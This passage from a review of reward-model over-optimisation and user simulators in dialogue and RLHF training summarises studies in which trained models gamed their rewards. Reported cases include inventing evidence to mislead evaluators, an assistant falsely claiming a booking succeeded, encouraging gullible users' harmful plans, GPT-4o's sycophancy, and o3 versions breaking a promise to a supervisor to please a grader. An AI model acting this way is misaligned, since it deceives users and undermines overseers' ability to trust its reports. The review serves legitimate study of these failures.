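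If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. Training reduces the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. For this pair, −ln P is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Behaviour cloning uses the same kind of loss, with moves in place of preferences.

The comparisons show which reply people preferred but not why. If the longer reply usually won because it was more informative, the reward model may learn that length itself is good. This mistake does little harm among ordinary replies, but a policy trained to score higher can write far longer replies than any in the data.

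### An experiment without people

Researchers had often seen this happen, but measuring it properly takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models and scored its replies with the gold model.

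They used two optimisation methods, *best-of-n* selection and ordinary reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged: the policy generates n replies, and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest.

One question in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 replies, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and that reply also scored well with the gold model. Out of 100, the small model scored a sentence about tornadoes highest. The top reply's score from the small model rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top reply was a definition of a pothole, which had the highest gold score of all. Results for a single question are noisy, but averages over many questions are much smoother.

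To compare amounts of optimisation, the team measured how far the policy had moved from where it started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's replies, of

ln (probability under the new policy / probability under the old one).

The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. If the new policy drops half of the old one's replies and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as the distance. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

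The average gold score, R, followed a simple curve for each method:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. Both depend on the reward model. The paper shows their values only in graphs, so the values used here for best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25, are illustrative. R is zero for the original policy and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores.

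| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here. Beyond that, the small reward model's score keeps climbing while the gold score falls, which is over-optimisation as defined earlier. Choosing from about 24 million replies would bring the gold score back to zero. The reinforcement learning formula puts the peak at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. It can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but it fitted the rest of the data well. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because the team chose it using results up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

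### Why the gold score turns down

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing the replies with the highest scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so on average half of the apparent gain is real. The chosen reply is worse than its score suggests, which is the optimizer's curse again, but replies with higher scores are still better on average.

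Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the reward model learned from, such as extremely long answers. This is simulator exploitation, except that the simulated person judges replies instead of responding to them. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less. More comparisons generally helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

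Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the two reward models' scores was also about the same for both policies. Only two sizes were tested, so these results are weak evidence about far larger policies.

The experiment resembles a cross-simulator test in which the second simulator is right by definition. That makes the measurements clean, but the gold model came from the same family as the models fitted to it, and its labels were always consistent. Real people disagree with each other and sometimes choose a reply that only appears to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues call this last problem the main thing their experiment leaves out.

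### How far the result has held up

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the best attainable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for this.

Their theory treats replies as random draws from a normal distribution. Optimisation picks out the good draws, and the comparisons limit how well anyone can tell which those are. The gain over the original policy can then grow no faster than

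√min(K, log M),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The team tested the part of the rule that concerns data by varying M from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √log M. If the two were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. The rule also implies that a developer who wants to double K without over-optimising needs to square the number of comparisons.

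The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better when the labels contained realistic noise. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every setting. Aouad and colleagues used no human judgements, and they selected or reweighted replies from a fixed policy rather than training one.

Over-optimisation also appears without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's general shape is better established than its exact formula. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) extends the problem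 to robots whose planners search for the actions with the highest learned reward.

### Fooling the model and fooling people

Gao and colleagues compared two scores, but real RLHF involves at least three quantities. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the reward used in training, the approval of people who see the reply, and whether the reply is correct. A policy can raise the reward in two ways without making its replies more correct.

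| | Training reward | People's approval | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fools only the model | Rises | Does not rise | Does not rise |
| Policy fools people too | Rises | Rises | Does not rise |

The tornado reply belongs in the first row if people would judge it as the gold model did. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another case that belongs there, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style as other common results of reward hacking. A reader can see that such replies are bad, just as a caller can tell that a six-part question is unreasonable. This is the same failure as overfitting to a simulated user, and a trial with people would reveal it.

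In the second row, the reward model may have predicted people's approval well. The error comes from the difference between what people approve of and what is good, so a more accurate model of approval would not remove it and might make it worse. If people were asked in a trial which system they prefer, the policy would appear to be a success.

### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure in two tasks where they could check whether the model's output was correct. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs.

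For the questions, they trained with two reward models in turn, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They lacked the data to fit a reward model for programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the collection, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually ran a couple of simple tests. This reward correlated with human judgements almost as strongly as people's judgements correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

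The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge replies from before and after training. The readers had the story and three minutes for each question, and the students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements | Wrong replies that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
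| Questions, specific model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. For programs, wrong judgements rose by almost exactly as much as approval, which suggests that nearly all of the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. In the first row, wrong judgements rose by much more than approval, so evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers. The arguments had become harder to judge as well as more convincing.

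After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators could no longer follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The model had never seen those tests, but it had learned to satisfy the kind of test that people write, which is why its method of exploiting the training reward also misled people.

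### How much of this survives criticism

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems in the question-answering experiments. The reward models never saw the story, so they could not distinguish true arguments from merely plausible ones. The policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of stories that averaged 5,000. According to GPT-4o, that was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Without enough information to answer correctly, the policy could raise its reward only by sounding more convincing. In the critics' reruns, it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

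They then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. In another run, they kept the other changes but cut the policy's stories short again and withheld the story from the reward model. The policy learned little, but its accuracy still didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains the lack of progress better than it explains the hacking, which may also have depended on the older model or its prompt.

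In a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defends both choices. They argue that developers with limited computing power often cut long inputs, and that people with little time can't check a long text either. The second point fairly describes some human judges. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning that the reward model was not given the story, and a developer who could supply the story would have good reason to do so.

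The critics did not repeat the trial with people, so the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers still holds for the policies that Wen and colleagues trained. The critique does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such policies. The programming result is less affected. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. The better evidence therefore comes from policies trained on a reward that the researchers wrote by hand to imitate human judges, not on a learned model.

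Chandna and colleagues' result also shows when reward hacking is less likely. When the story was available, correct answers were easier to defend, so accuracy and reward rose together. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained directly on correctness, as the model improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### A vulnerable minority

Unlike annotators, users reveal a good deal about themselves to the model in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a policy might do with that information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models supplied the ratings and, in two of the four settings, also wrote the user's later messages.

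In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users asked for support in harmful plans such as drug use or theft, and the assistant learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the risks when someone asked whether to try something dangerous.

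These results came from experiments in which every user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for the conversations about harmful plans. The team therefore divided the users in those conversations into two groups. One group had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded encouragement. The others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their plans while advising everyone else properly. This also happened when the background didn't say outright that the user was gullible.

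Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language did not reveal the problem, because the assistant's scores after training with 2% vulnerable users were no different from before. Filtering the training data did not reliably solve it either. When another language model removed harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but more often talked users out of booking.

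Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful behaviour, so the assistant was not exploiting an accidental error in a model of people. The experiment shows what training can find if such users exist, but it does not measure how common they are. The researchers did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. If 2% of real people did respond this way, the behaviour would earn their approval too.

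An ordinary trial would probably miss it. Suh and colleagues had about 90 people for each pair of assistants. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a trial of that size has a 16% chance of including none of its members. On average it would include about two, and they would give the assistant high marks.

### Thumbs-up from real users

Something similar reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

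OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several earlier studies that suggest the same cause: preference data tends to favour agreeable replies.

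The ratings came from real people, so a simulated user's errors can't be to blame. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a learned model of the ratings to train the policy. If it did, that model could have added its own errors, but the company's final check didn't depend on it. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. Automated tests also generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results.

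This is good evidence that approval from real people can be a misleading training signal. It can't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no version of the model with only the ratings removed. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI says that by the Sunday after the release, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. The same public that approved of individual replies could object to the pattern once it had seen enough of them. A brief comparison gives people little chance to see the pattern, so their approval may differ from quality partly because they have had too little time with the model.

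### Learning what the grader wants

So far each policy has learned particular behaviours that score well. A more capable policy could instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. These two kinds of policy are hard to tell apart in training because both earn a high reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained both copies further on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so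 the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

The main test of honesty was run on the earliest and latest versions. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards completion | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
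| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the larger change was that it mostly kept the promise after reading that honesty would score well. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. The team also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, but on two of the four main sets the increase was small and uncertain.

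Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as later versions absorbing documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. However, they tested only unfinished versions of one model, with false beliefs trained into them. The grader described in the documents was an automatic one for programming tasks, not a model of human judgement. The experiment is still relevant to RLHF because the same strategy would work with any grader, including one fitted to people's preferences.

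It also suggests a limit to cross-simulator tests. A fixed habit, such as needless apologies, should stop earning reward when a different judge does the scoring. But a policy that adapts to its judge could score well with the second judge too, provided it correctly inferred what that judge rewards.

### Set against the dialogue record

A booking policy could gain from a simulated caller's error only if the call still ended with the right restaurant, because a program checked the result. When a policy exploits an error in a reward model, the error raises its reward directly. The early simulated users are therefore better evidence about models that predict what people do than about models that predict what people approve of. In the dialogue research, the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with plain role-play comes closest to the second case. Its training judges scored it much higher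 than before, but people noticed no improvement.

The amount of optimisation is harder to compare. Gao and colleagues measured distance from a sensible starting policy, but most booking policies started from random behaviour, so they have no equivalent distance. The dialogue policies did have far fewer options. The broadband system chose between two ways to name an object, while best-of-n selection chose from as many as 60,000 complete replies. Serban and colleagues froze part of their policy, and Suh and colleagues stopped training when the practice score levelled off. Many of the dialogue trials may have tested policies that had not yet passed the peak of the curve, which would help explain why they found so little harm.

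A booking policy also could not deceive anyone, because it only picked from a short list of acts. It could not invent a statistic or guess from a caller's manner that the caller was gullible. Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger policy over-optimises sooner, but they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that their curves might not hold for models that could. The versions of o3 were closer to having that ability, since some reasoned explicitly about how to satisfy their graders.

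Finally, a person who asked for a cheap Italian restaurant can usually tell whether the system found one, which gives some protection against a policy that fools its users. That protection was never complete. Customers in τ-bench could not see the database, and Williams and colleagues' simulated travellers could not see the booking error. Kreyssig and colleagues let callers decide whether a call had succeeded, as did Shi and colleagues, so neither trial could have caught a policy that fooled the callers. The broadband trial could have caught one, because the researchers also checked whether the cables were in the right sockets.

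## Experiments that try to prevent exploitation

A remedy can help test what caused a failure. If a policy does better with people after training with more varied simulated users, its original simulator probably had a coverage gap. Exploitation may also have contributed, because a trick that works on one simulator earns less reward when the policy must satisfy others too. If a policy does better when training stops early, over-optimisation is the more likely cause. Either conclusion requires a score from something other than the training simulator, and few teams have used people for this.

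### Training with several simulators

In *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (2023), Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained one restaurant system with four simulated users at once. Three came from a 2019 study by Shi and colleagues, and the fourth was new and based on GPT, an early language model.

For the first 40,000 training dialogues, each simulator was equally likely to play the user. After that, the program regularly tested the system on 200 dialogues with each simulator and gave more practice with those it served badly. The chance of picking simulator j was proportional to

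1 / (x<sub>j</sub> + √(2 ln t / T<sub>j</sub>) − 0.75 x<sub>min</sub>).

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the system's success rate with simulator j, x<sub>min</sub> is the lowest of these rates, t is the number of dialogues so far and T<sub>j</sub> is the number with simulator j. If the system succeeds 90% of the time with one simulator and 60% with another, the formula without the square root gives 1/0.45 and 1/0.15, so the harder simulator gets 75% of the practice.

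The square root comes from a standard method for choosing among slot machines, where it favours machines the player has seldom tried. In this formula it makes seldom-used simulators less likely to be picked, because it increases the denominator. The mistake does little harm, since the term is only a few hundredths by that stage.

Five volunteers then held 50 dialogues with each system.

| System trained with | Success with three unseen simulators | Success with people |
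|---|---|---|
| Agenda, template | 80.7% | 76% |
| Agenda, retrieval | 92.3% | 84% |
| Learned, template | 72.3% | 34% |
| GPT | 81.8% | 58% |
| All four, equal shares | 93.4% | 92% |
| All four, adaptive shares | 94.7% | 92% |

Training with all four simulators clearly beat training with a single simulator in three of the four comparisons. Its 8-point lead over the fourth, the best single simulator, has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be chance. A developer who uses all four doesn't need to know in advance which one is best. Adapting each simulator's share of the training made training faster, but the resulting system did no better with people than one trained with equal shares.

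The 34% is surprising because the system trained with the learned template simulator solved 78.1% of people's problems in Shi and colleagues' trial. It appears to be the same system, since the two papers report identical success rates for it with the six original simulators. But Shi and colleagues gave half credit for partly solved problems, while Liu and colleagues' volunteers had to check that the system had understood the goal and supplied everything requested. Lenient scoring may therefore partly explain why success rates dropped only modestly with people in the earlier trials.

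A further experiment points to a coverage gap, meaning that training had left out a kind of user. When Liu and colleagues trained a system with every simulator except the agenda retrieval one, it succeeded with that simulator 55.5% of the time, hardly better than the 54.0% for the system trained with agenda templates alone. Including the retrieval simulator in training raised the figure to 89.5%. If the template-trained system had mainly been exploiting quirks of its own simulator, practice with two more simulators should have weakened those habits and raised the score well above 54.0%.

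The team also trained a system with the simulators one after another. Just after practising with the retrieval simulator, the system succeeded with it 93.0% of the time. Its success rate with that simulator fell to 59.5% after training with the learned template simulator, and to 47.5% after training with the GPT simulator. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to forgetting. Zeng and colleagues attribute their low-temperature agent's falling score to simulator hacking, but forgetting could also explain it.

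### Cloned users in small doses

Building several simulators by hand takes a lot of work, but a developer can make many imperfect copies of one. In *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) trained five small networks to imitate the same rule-based simulator. Each network started from different random weights, so the copies made different mistakes.

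The method starts with an ordinary conversation between the policy and the original simulator. One of the copies then takes over the user's side from some point in that conversation, creating a new branch of at most five turns. The branches add a fifth as much experience as the original conversations provide. The table compares this method with using no copies and with using them without restriction, for three learning algorithms.

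| Algorithm | Original simulator only | Unrestricted copies | Short branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 77.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| DQN | 74.4% | 72.1% | 85.2% |
| GDPL | 86.5% | 72.8% | 93.2% |

Success fell with all three algorithms when the copies were used without restriction and rose when the branches were short. Beyond a certain point, longer branches, more copies or a larger share of experience from the copies also made the results worse. The simulation lemma would suggest that short branches work better, since a copy's errors have less time to build up in five turns than in a whole conversation.

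The experiment involved no people and used the original simulator as the test user. This makes it a clean test of model error, since it shows how a policy trained on flawed copies of the simulator performs with the original. It can't show whether training on varied copies would prepare a policy for people who behave differently from the original simulator.

### Mixing real and simulated conversations

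Tang and colleagues kept retraining their copies as the policy changed, but only on conversations with the original rule-based simulator. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) keeps correcting the simulator against real users. Its system for booking cinema tickets repeats three steps. The policy talks to a real user and learns from the result. The simulator, a small network, then trains on the same conversation. Finally, the policy practises with the corrected simulator in several conversations. The network predicts the user's next act, the reward and whether the conversation ends, so it is both responder and evaluator.

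The team first tested the method using the rule-based simulator of Li and colleagues in place of real users. Each table row that includes simulated practice uses ten simulated conversations for every "real" one.

| Policy learns from | Success after 100 "real" dialogues | After 300 |
|---|---|---|
| "Real" dialogues only | 42.6% | 64.8% |
| Also a simulator that never changes | 58.8% | 64.1% |
| Also a simulator that is kept up to date | 66.2% | 78.4% |
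| Ten times as many "real" dialogues | 79.4% | 83.6% |

A fixed simulator helped the policy at first, but the benefit was gone by 300 dialogues, while an updated simulator still helped. The policy may have moved into conversations that the fixed simulator imitated poorly. A more mundane explanation is that both simulators began with recordings of people, but the "real" user here was a rule-based program, so the updated simulator could also learn to imitate a different kind of user.

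Peng and colleagues then trained policies with real people. After 150 dialogues, the policy that learned only from people succeeded 40.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the one that also practised with an updated simulator. This is good evidence that a learned human model can help when people keep correcting it. However, the policies were still at an early stage, and the team had noticed that poor simulated practice does more harm later. They therefore used a rule of thumb to reduce the amount of simulated practice as training went on.

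*Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2018) replaces the rule of thumb with a filter. It trains a second network, a discriminator, to estimate the probability that a conversation is real. The policy can learn from a simulated conversation only if this estimate is between 0.45 and 0.55, meaning the discriminator cannot tell whether the conversation is real or simulated. In the next table, the "real" user is again a rule-based simulator.

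| Simulated conversations per "real" one | Filter | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 54.7% | 71.3% | 80.7% |
| 4 | Trained | 74.7% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| 9 | None | 57.3% | 55.3% | 48.0% |
| 9 | Trained | 63.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| 9 | Untrained | 71.3% | 84.0% | 74.0% |

With nine simulated conversations per real one and no filter, success declined as training continued. The filter seems to have prevented this, but a discriminator that had never learned to recognise real conversations did at least as well. Each figure comes from only 150 test dialogues, so differences of several points mean little, but the table provides no evidence that the filter helped by selecting realistic conversations.

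The system with the filter also did significantly better than the one without it when people tested them. For the main comparison, Su and colleagues used the versions from epoch 100, when the filtered system with four simulated conversations led by 20 points in simulation. By epoch 300 it trailed by 8.7 points. The trial is therefore evidence that the filtered system learns faster, but not that its final policy is better.

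A filter for realism is also a weak defence in principle. In the 2005 flight-booking experiment, the caller simulated by the bigram model kept answering implicit confirmations. Each answer looked normal, and the error was in how often the caller gave them. A discriminator that reads one conversation at a time could easily miss such an error.

### Simulators trained to fool a discriminator

The discriminator can also improve the simulator directly. In *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*, Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023) first trained a small network to predict what restaurant callers did next. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when a discriminator classified its response as a real caller's. The method is adversarial because the simulator and discriminator compete, but the simulated caller does not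 try to defeat the booking system.

The best adversarial simulator predicted real callers' recorded acts less accurately than the ordinary one, scoring 34.0 out of 100 compared with 49.5. But its behaviour was more varied, and policies trained with it did better in cross-simulator tests.

| Policies trained with | Success with neural simulators | Success with agenda simulator | Success according to people |
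|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural simulator | 76.4% | 72.7% | 86.6% |
| Adversarial neural simulator | 77.2% | 88.7% | 88.2% |
| Agenda simulator | 75.1% | 96.7% | 88.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 8.3 points is an average across the two simulators, and nearly all of it comes from the agenda simulator. Keizer and colleagues point out that this simulator can get stuck in a loop, which probably exaggerates the differences. In about 200 dialogues with people per group of policies, the gain was 1.6 points, give or take 6.4. People still rated the adversarially trained policies slightly higher on all four questions about quality. When asked whether the system understood them, they gave those policies an average of 4.93 out of 6, compared with 4.61 for the others.

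If the system had learned harmful tricks from the ordinary simulator, a better simulator should have made a clear difference to callers. It didn't, so there was probably little exploitation to prevent. The gain was also large with the agenda simulator and small with people, as in Kreyssig and colleagues' trial.

### Training the system and the simulator together

A simulator that changes along with the policy might prevent the policy from repeatedly exploiting the same error. It might also make matters worse, because two programs that share a reward can learn behavior that works only with each other.

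Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, which used a bargaining game. Two players exchange messages to divide a few books, hats and balls. The players value the items differently, and neither can see the other's values. A player can earn up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The team trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved one copy by reinforcement learning against another. When they updated both copies, the messages drifted away from human language, so they kept the partner fixed and gave the learner one imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

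These measures kept the language intelligible but did not prevent exploitation. The table shows the average score and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. "Look-ahead" means the agent simulated the rest of the negotiation for each of ten possible messages and sent the one with the best expected result.

| Agent | Score with model | Deals with model | Score with people | Deals with people |
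|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Look-ahead | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the model and lowered it by 0.4 against people, though the loss is small and might be chance. The agents that had trained or planned for a high score missed deals with people because they tended to repeat the same demand in new words. The model often gave in, whereas people preferred to walk away with nothing. The agent that used both methods also frustrated its human partners by opening messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. In the recordings, such words usually came at the end of a negotiation, so Lewis and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to expect no further haggling after them.

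This is the clearest case of simulator exploitation in a dialogue trial with people, because the researchers identified tactics that worked on a learned human model and backfired on humans. It also shows that exploitation can come with real gains. Look-ahead raised the score with people from 4.7 to 5.2, though it relied on the same flawed model. The score with people fell back to 4.6 only when the team combined look-ahead with reinforcement learning, which produced the highest score against the model.

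Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, trained a booking system and a simulated user together without such obvious drift. They first trained both on recorded dialogues, then rewarded them turn by turn. The system earned points for asking new questions and giving correct answers, and the simulated user for giving new information and answering the system's questions. Reinforcement learning changed which dialogue acts the two programs chose, not which words they used, so they had less opportunity to develop a private language.

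The system and simulated user completed 58.0% of tasks before reinforcement learning, 70.3% when only the system continued to learn and 73.0% when both did. But the two trained programs were talking to each other in the last case, so the extra 2.7 points may have come only from the simulated user becoming easier to serve. Tseng and colleagues also had 14 people compare transcripts, and these raters preferred the trained pair's dialogues for flow 79% of the time and judged its simulated user more human-like 70.5% of the time. No human talked to the system, so the experiment can't show whether joint training reduces exploitation.

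### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues used are a rough way of holding a policy back. Language-model developers more often charge the policy for moving. If π₀ is the starting policy and r the score of a reply, training maximises the average of

r − β ln (probability under π / probability under π₀).

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and β sets how strongly the rule penalizes it. For a single choice, the best policy under this rule multiplies each option's starting probability by e<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1.

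The booking line, which can begin a call in two ways, shows both the benefit and the drawback of the penalty. In simulation, the open question earns 15.7 points and asking item by item earns 13.0, but with real callers the open question earns only 1.9. Suppose the starting policy asks the open question in 10% of calls.

| Penalty | Calls with open question | Average score with people | Average score if the simulator had been right |
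|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| β = 3 | 21% | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| β = 1 | 62% | 6.1 | 14.7 |
| None | 100% | 1.9 | 15.7 |

A strong penalty limits the damage from the simulator's error, but it would also have prevented most of a real improvement if the simulator had been right. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the two cases. The penalty also preserves the starting policy's faults, and it makes little sense for booking policies that begin by acting at random.

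A penalty is closely related to stopping training early. In their reward-model experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The best test of a penalty on real customers is Virtual Taobao's penalty for unusual rankings, which raised sales. The evidence from dialogue for stopping early is weaker. It comes mainly from Kreyssig and colleagues, who saw performance on a second simulator decline with longer training but could not confirm the decline with people.

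Another kind of penalty applies to the network's weights instead of its behaviour. When Tseng and colleagues adapted their programs to a new subject with only 300 dialogues, they used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier subjects. With it, a combined score for success and wording was 66.9 instead of 60.8 before reinforcement learning, and 73.5 instead of 68.8 afterwards. Their purpose was to prevent forgetting, so the result provides little evidence about exploitation.

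### Learning from people without a simulator

The most direct way to prevent exploitation is to train without a simulated user. *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) trained a telephone guide to Cambridge restaurants and pubs entirely on calls from people. Conventional algorithms needed around 100,000 dialogues for such a system. The team's algorithm, based on a statistical method called a Gaussian process, needed far fewer because it assumes that similar situations have similar values, so each call improves many estimates at once. It also tracks how uncertain each estimate is. On every turn, it draws a random value from each action's plausible range and takes the action with the highest draw, so it seldom repeats actions that have clearly failed.

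The system started with a random policy, and callers pressed 1 at the end of a call if they thought they had succeeded. After 680 calls, its success rate by this measure was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained to convergence with a simulator. The experiment continued to 2,960 calls from 252 people. The results for "learning from callers" below cover the whole period, including the poor early calls.

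| Policy | Callers reported success | Task fully completed | Reported success when task was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.3% | 17.7% | 26% |
| Learning from callers | 76.9% | 53.8% | 57% |
| Trained with simulator | 85.7% | 63.7% | 68% |

In the second half of the experiment, the simulator-trained policy and the one that learned from callers were still level after adjusting for speech recognition errors. If exploitation had seriously damaged the simulator-trained policy, the other should eventually have overtaken it. This suggests that the simulator's errors did little harm here, although noisy ratings may have held back the policy that learned from callers.

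Callers could easily tell when a system acting at random had failed, but they often rated a sensible system as successful without having received everything they were told to ask for. After about 1,500 calls, reported success and actual completion began to diverge. Gašić and colleagues later retrained a policy on only the 1,362 calls, out of 1,952, in which the caller's verdict matched the record. In tests with a simulated user, it outperformed a policy trained on all 1,952. Training with real callers avoids a simulator's errors about what callers do, but if those callers also judge the system, they can still approve of calls that failed. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025 with thumbs-up ratings of GPT-4o.

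### Which remedies have reached language models

Most of these experiments, including those on training with several simulators, branching to cloned users, and joint training, used small networks and a narrow booking task. Later work on Deep Dyna-Q kept a similar setup, and *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (2024) still used cinema bookings and a small policy network.

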